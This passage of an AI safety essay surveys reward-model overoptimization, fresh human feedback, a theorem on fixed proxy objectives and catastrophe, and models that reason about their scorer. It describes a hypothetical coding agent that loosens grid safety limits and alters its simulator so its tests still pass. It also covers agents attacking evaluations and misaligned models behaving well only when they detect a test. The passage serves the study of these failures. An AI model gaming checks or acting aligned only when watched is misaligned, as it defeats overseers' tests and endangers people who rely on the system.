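Another argument concerns training in which people keep rating the current model's answers and developers keep updating the reward model. If the policy exploits an error in the reward model, the exploit becomes common, raters see it, and the next reward model penalizes it. At worst, the policy moves from one exploit to another and never becomes useful. The problem is then sample efficiency, meaning how many human labels it takes to get a good model.

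Optimists say that learning from human feedback already needs fairly few labels, and fewer as models grow. Sceptics reply that the cost could still be enormous. Making a reward model harder to exploit might make the number of labels needed grow linearly rather than exponentially with the difficulty of the task. Human feedback may also suit some tasks much better than others, and companies will have commercial reasons to automate the other tasks anyway, using less reliable proxies.

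Gao and colleagues estimate the gain from k rounds of fresh labels as βd log k, where d is the distance. With β = 0.1 and d = e², each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.51. Going from one round to two requires one more reward model, but going from 64 to 128 requires 64 more. At a fixed distance, the number of labels needed therefore grows exponentially with the gain.

If each round instead covers the full distance e² from where the last one stopped, each adds 0.74 in the earlier example, and the total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Both calculations assume that α, β and the gold standard stay the same in later rounds, but human raters may find the later answers much harder to judge than the first ones.

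Evidence from other systems is mixed. Eight well-chosen labels repaired Dandapanthula and colleagues' judge of clinical notes, and practice corrects a robot's critic in a similar way. But fifteen rounds of retraining on evolved images did not protect Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifiers, even though the images were plainly not digits. Each round removed some errors, but images evolved afterward exposed others.

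Fresh feedback also stops helping when people cannot judge the answers. If an invented proof convinces the raters, further ratings will only reinforce the reward model's high score for it. Developers might train the reward model to output "I don't know" for answers like this, then use AI to help people judge the uncertain cases. The reward model would have to detect inputs that exploit it, which is probably easier than resisting them all but still hard.

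Without fresh feedback, the usual precaution is to stop training early. Researchers limit the number of reinforcement-learning steps because selection against any one reward model is useful only up to a point, as Westover and Khandelwal explain in a post they co-wrote for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They make a similar argument about repeated changes to an AI system, each of which is another chance for it to become misaligned.

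### A fixed objective and a very capable optimizer

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an extremely capable agent that receives no fresh feedback. A designer specifies a proxy reward for outcomes once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper's theorem doesn't depend on how the agent finds that policy.

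One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent acting at random would do little harm, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

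They define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward, which in the grid example corresponds to leaving things as they are. The lower one is the value obtained by a capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward, unrelated to the true one. An outcome level is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. To stay above V, the proxy must contain at least

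(1/p) · KL(V ‖ v) bits of information about the true reward.

Here v is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained there, and KL is the divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V and v. The highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over possible environments, is p. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to rank enough safe alternatives.

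If V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the KL is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A human comparison of two answers provides at most one bit, so training on comparisons alone would take about 4 billion of them. Gao and colleagues used 100,000. Other sources, such as the text on which language models are pretrained, could in principle easily provide half a gigabyte of information, but it is unclear how much of that text bears on the true reward.

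Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger totals, supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than a full description needs. The total reaches that size only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

The theorem's main assumption, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, is also a strong one. It means that learning one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Reward models generalize more broadly than this, sometimes wrongly, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

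They also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than the higher baseline when combined with a KL penalty toward uninformed behaviour. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them. This fits the language-model experiments, where gold scores rose and then fell, and the hard part was also knowing when to stop.

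If the theorem's conditions hold, avoiding the scorer's gradient offers only temporary protection. Best-of-n approaches the proxy's maximum very slowly and in practice stops far short of it, but a better method would get closer. Marklund and colleagues propose updating the objective as the agent acts, which is similar to the argument for fresh feedback. They leave open whether their result applies to models that developers train for a limited time and then freeze. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximize anything during use, though it might behave as if it did.

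### Systems that model their own scorer

The 2022 overoptimization curves don't cover adversarial failure, which Gao and colleagues did not expect from the models of that time. A more capable system may know that it is being scored and form a theory of how the scoring works. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that carried out an attack during an evaluation seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the evaluation was scored.

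The distinction between having a scorer's gradient and having only its scores matters less for a model that can predict what its scorer rewards. Such a model can work out on its own how to raise its score, and can revise a draft many times in its reasoning before it submits an answer. The developer sees only one sample and one score, even though the model has already searched through many revisions.

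It also weakens the case for keeping a test out of training. A model may have read about similar tests in its training text or met them in other parts of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* notes that the ability to get around a test can appear late in training, so a test may work better on an early version of a model than on the finished one.

Suppose a misaligned model recognizes 95% of test questions as tests and behaves well on those. It passes a one-question test at least 95% of the time, more often than the aligned models in MacDermott's example. With 100 questions, the chance that it recognizes every one falls to 0.6%, if it recognizes each one independently of the others. A model that behaves well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested could still pass them all.
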